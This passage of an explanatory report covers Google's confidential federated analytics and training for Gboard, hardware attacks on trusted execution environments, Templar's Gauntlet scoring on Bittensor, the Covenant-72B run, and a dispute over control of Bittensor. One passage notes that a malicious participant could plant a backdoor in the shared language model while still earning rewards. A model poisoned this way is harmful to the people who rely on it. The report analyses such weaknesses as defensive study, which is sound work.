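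2. The phone checks that a genuine processor signed the attestation. It also checks that a public log contains both the key service's program and the access policy.
3. It encrypts its data, ties them to the policy and uploads them. Google can store the result but not decrypt it.
4. Later, Google starts a processing program in sealed hardware. The key service checks that program's attestation and releases the decryption key only if the policy lists the program.
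5. The program combines many uploads, adds noise for differential privacy and releases the result. The key service records that the data have been used.

The log is Rekor, an append-only record run by an independent non-profit. Phones accept only policies that appear in it, so Google cannot secretly give one user a weaker policy than everyone else. A signed log is enough for this, without miners or tokens.

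The limit on repeated use prevents Google from averaging out the noise. Suppose a program counts the phones on which people typed a certain word, and its noise typically shifts the count by 10. If Google could run the program 100 times with fresh noise and average the results, the typical error would fall to 1. Several machines therefore keep copies of the usage record, and an operator who restarts them all to erase it also destroys the decryption keys.

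The design also protects a real phone if the operator surrounds it with thousands of fake ones. In secure aggregation, the fake phones could leave out their share of the noise. Here the program adds all the noise, and the phone checks the program before uploading anything.

### From counting words to training models

Google first used the system in its phone keyboard, Gboard, to find new words that people were typing. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) report that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the previous method took weeks. In the previous method, phones added noise before uploading, with a privacy budget of 10 per phone per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. The new budget is ln 3, or about 1.1, per phone per week, which is a much stronger guarantee.

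By October 2025, Google was also using the system to study its Recorder app. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that runs in sealed hardware and sorts transcripts by topic, so analysts see only noisy totals. In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* described analytics as the system's main use and model training as a promising next step.

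Google took that step in 2026. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's system now trains Gboard's language models in production. Phones no longer compute gradients but upload their training data in encrypted form to sealed hardware, which does all the training. This departs from the original idea of federated learning, in which the data never leave the phone. Google now uses a broader definition, under which participants must keep control over their data and over which programs may use them.

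Collecting the uploads first makes training more efficient. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones in 38 days, partly because some phones disconnected or never received a task. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

The new system also needs less noise, because it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. One English model was trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 uploads per round, or 32.5 million contributions in total. With 11.8 million uploads available, the program needed to use each one at most three times, about 1,800 rounds apart. In the old system, a phone could contribute up to eight times, as little as 561 rounds apart, so the same privacy guarantee would have required almost twice as much noise.

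Daly and colleagues compared the resulting model with the existing one in a live test, with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and how often people changed suggestions stayed about the same, although the new model used a third of the privacy budget. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The largest model so far has 10 million parameters, and much larger ones may require sealed graphics processors.

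### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the log, including people whose phones don't take part. An auditor can list every program that might process the uploads, rebuild each one from source code and check how it adds noise. Google can keep some parts secret, such as the model's starting parameters, which it supplies when the program starts, so it could still load a model with trap weights. But it would see only the noisy result, and the differential privacy guarantee holds even for such a model.

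The public log makes a bad program visible but does not prevent its use. Google signs its own programs and policies, so phones would accept a policy with too little noise until somebody noticed. Eichner and colleagues suggest requiring a second signature from an independent auditor, but the production system they described in March 2025 did not require one.

The key service deletes old keys after a set time, but it relies on a clock that the operator controls. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify the deletion. They also leave open the problem of side channels, such as running time, file sizes and patterns of memory access, which may let an operator learn something about the data without decrypting them.

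The phone's checks are part of an app, and Google writes both Gboard and the server programs. Eichner and colleagues publish the checking code, but note that app makers might not build their apps in a way outsiders can reproduce. Users must therefore still trust Gboard to send their text only to the sealed hardware.

The system cannot tell whether the uploaded data are genuine, although it limits each phone's influence on the result. Sealed hardware on the participants' side could give more protection. Daly and colleagues mention OpenFL, an Intel system in which participants train inside such hardware so that the server can check which program produced each update. This check would stop the same false updates as a zero-knowledge proof of training, with far less computation.

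### Attacks on the hardware

Google's system uses processor technology from AMD and Intel, and researchers have broken both. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and memory. The researchers extracted secret keys from fully updated machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but announces no fix, because AMD's security promises do not cover physical attacks.

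Other attacks do not need such a device. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to forge attestations on the first generation of AMD processors with the relevant protection. This matters to any service that still accepts attestations from those processors.

An attacker who forged an attestation could make an ordinary computer look like sealed hardware running an approved program, and the key service would give it the decryption keys. Nothing unusual would appear in the public log. Eichner and colleagues say their first version does not address physical attacks, side channels or processor flaws. But the people who run the data centre are best placed to attach a device to a server, and the system is supposed to protect users from them too.

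The hardware still makes abuse harder. Eichner and colleagues argue that users' privacy fails only if the processor's protection breaks and someone inside the platform also exploits the weakness. A curious analyst or an intruder with ordinary access to the servers would get only encrypted files. The protection is much weaker against an operator that tampers with its own machines. Cheu and colleagues also have to assume that the operator does not collude with the processor's manufacturer.

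Google has responded by adding cryptography for some uses. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) say they expect researchers to find new side channels, so they run a secure aggregation protocol inside the sealed hardware. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and small committees of phones help decrypt only the total. If the hardware fails, an attacker still cannot read individual values. Google announced the method for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content.

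That protection works for totals, but the new Gboard training program has to read the text itself. Google therefore relies less on hardware for some analytics but more for training. If the hardware's security failed during training, an attacker could read what people had typed without reconstructing it from gradients.

### Gauntlet's scores and payments

Templar trains language models on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in tokens for work on AI. Unlike DeepChain's DeepCoins, Bittensor's tokens have a market price. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) put their total value at about $2.12 billion. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, Templar's scoring system, and a training run that anyone could join without approval.

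Validators do the scoring. They put up tokens as a stake and can lose some of them for dishonest or faulty work. A round proceeds as follows.

1. Each participant receives its own portion of a public dataset, trains on it and uploads a compressed update before a deadline. It may train on additional data too.
2. A validator runs quick checks on many participants. It looks for late or malformed updates and for participants whose copy of the model is out of date.
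3. It chooses a few participants at random and tests how much each update Δ reduces the model's loss on random text.
4. It repeats the test on the text assigned to that participant, where an honest update should help more.
5. It combines the results into a score, which determines the participant's pay.
6. The 15 participants with the highest scores have their updates averaged into the model, with equal weight.

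The test in step 3 computes

L(w) − L(w − βΔ)

where L is the loss, w the current model and β a small step size. The result varies a lot from round to round, so the validator only ranks the participants it has tested and updates a long-term rating for each, much as chess players gain or lose rating points. In the first run, validators could test five participants per round.

Step 4 is meant to catch copying. Updates are visible to everyone, so a participant could copy another's before the deadline, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. A copied update reduces the loss on random text, but it has no added advantage on the text assigned to the copier. The validator keeps a running average μ, adding a positive value when the update does better on the assigned text than on random text and a negative value when it does worse. For a copier, μ should stay near zero.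 The final score is μ times the rating, so even a good rating earns little when μ is near zero.

Each failed quick check multiplies μ by 0.75, so less than a quarter of it remains after five failures in a row. The participant loses future income, but Gauntlet, unlike DeepChain, does not take a deposit from it.

Payments rise with the square of the score. If Sₖ is participant k's score and Sₘᵢₙ the lowest score, its share is

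(Sₖ − Sₘᵢₙ)² / Σⱼ (Sⱼ − Sₘᵢₙ)²

With scores of 1, 2 and 4, the three participants receive 0%, 10% and 90%. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule to encourage people to combine their computers into one strong participant instead of registering many weak ones. The rule does this only if combining the computers raises the score enough. If ten identities each score 1 above the minimum, the squares of those margins add up to 10. A single participant using all ten computers would have to score more than √10, or about 3.2, above the minimum to earn more.

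### What the first open run tested

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The model performed about as well as a conventionally trained comparison model, and both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. During the first half of training, it learned faster than the comparison model. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants processed more data than the standard program required, or otherwise improved their updates, to earn more.

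Gauntlet can measure training so directly because the data are public. To test whether a participant used its assigned text, the validator must have a copy of that text, which would be impossible with a hospital's private scans. Participants also publish access keys for the storage that holds their updates, so training on patient records this way would expose the records much as BlockFL would.

Lidin and colleagues designed Gauntlet to prevent copying and duplicate registrations, but they do not measure how often participants tried either or succeeded. Validators also have an incentive to cheat. They post scores publicly, so one could save work by repeating another's scores instead of testing updates, a form of the verifier's dilemma.

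Gauntlet offers less protection against a participant who wants to damage the model. It scales all updates to the same size before averaging them, so that one enormous update cannot dominate. But an attacker among the top 15 still supplies a fifteenth of the average in every round, and might earn tokens while planting a backdoor. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their system remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that the scores do not detect.

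### Covenant-72B

The same group, by then called Covenant AI, used Gauntlet for a much larger model. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words), mostly from public web pages. They describe it as the largest collaborative training run over the internet as of March 2026.

At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and 16.9 had theirs included. The system accepted at most 20 updates per round and kept spare participants ready to replace any that dropped out, so the difference does not measure cheating. Nobody needed permission to join, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are expensive data-centre hardware. The experiment therefore provides little evidence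 about ordinary home computers.

In each round, each participant trained for 20 minutes, taking 30 local steps. Compression made the updates more than 146 times smaller, so exchanging them took about 70 seconds. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run restricted to approved participants, each exchange took 8.3 minutes, even though the model was about a seventh of the size. However, INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates less often.

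The table compares results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Who trained it | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | anyone with suitable hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% |
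| LLM360 K2 | one organisation | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 | one organisation | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% |

On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, slightly below K2 and Llama 2. The models differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of open participation. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was far behind the leading models by 2026. Still, the run shows that strangers paid in tokens can train a large, usable model together. Lidin and colleagues report no deliberate attack on it, so it does not show how the model would have fared against a determined saboteur.

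### The dispute over control of Bittensor

Anyone could join the network, but some parties had more control over it than others. In the first Gauntlet run, the validator with the largest stake chose the list of top participants and supplied the official copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues presented this as a simplification that later versions could remove. Bittensor's founders and developers also had influence over the blockchain itself, though people later disagreed about how much.

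In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called the network's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie". According to Unchained, Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over its governance. Dare also alleged that Steeves had stopped token payments to Covenant's projects and sold large amounts of tokens to pressure the group. Steeves denied having special privileges and described the sales as normal market activity, according to TodayOnChain's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor Amid Decentralization Concerns, TAO Drops 18%*. Dare and Steeves had co-authored the Gauntlet paper a year earlier.

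Bittensor's token lost more than 15% of its value when the news broke. A participant who spends $90 on computing to earn tokens worth $100 would lose money after a fall of that size, even if Gauntlet scored the work fairly. If Dare's account is right, one person could also cut off a project's payments altogether. Covenant has since begun building its own network, according to IQ.wiki.
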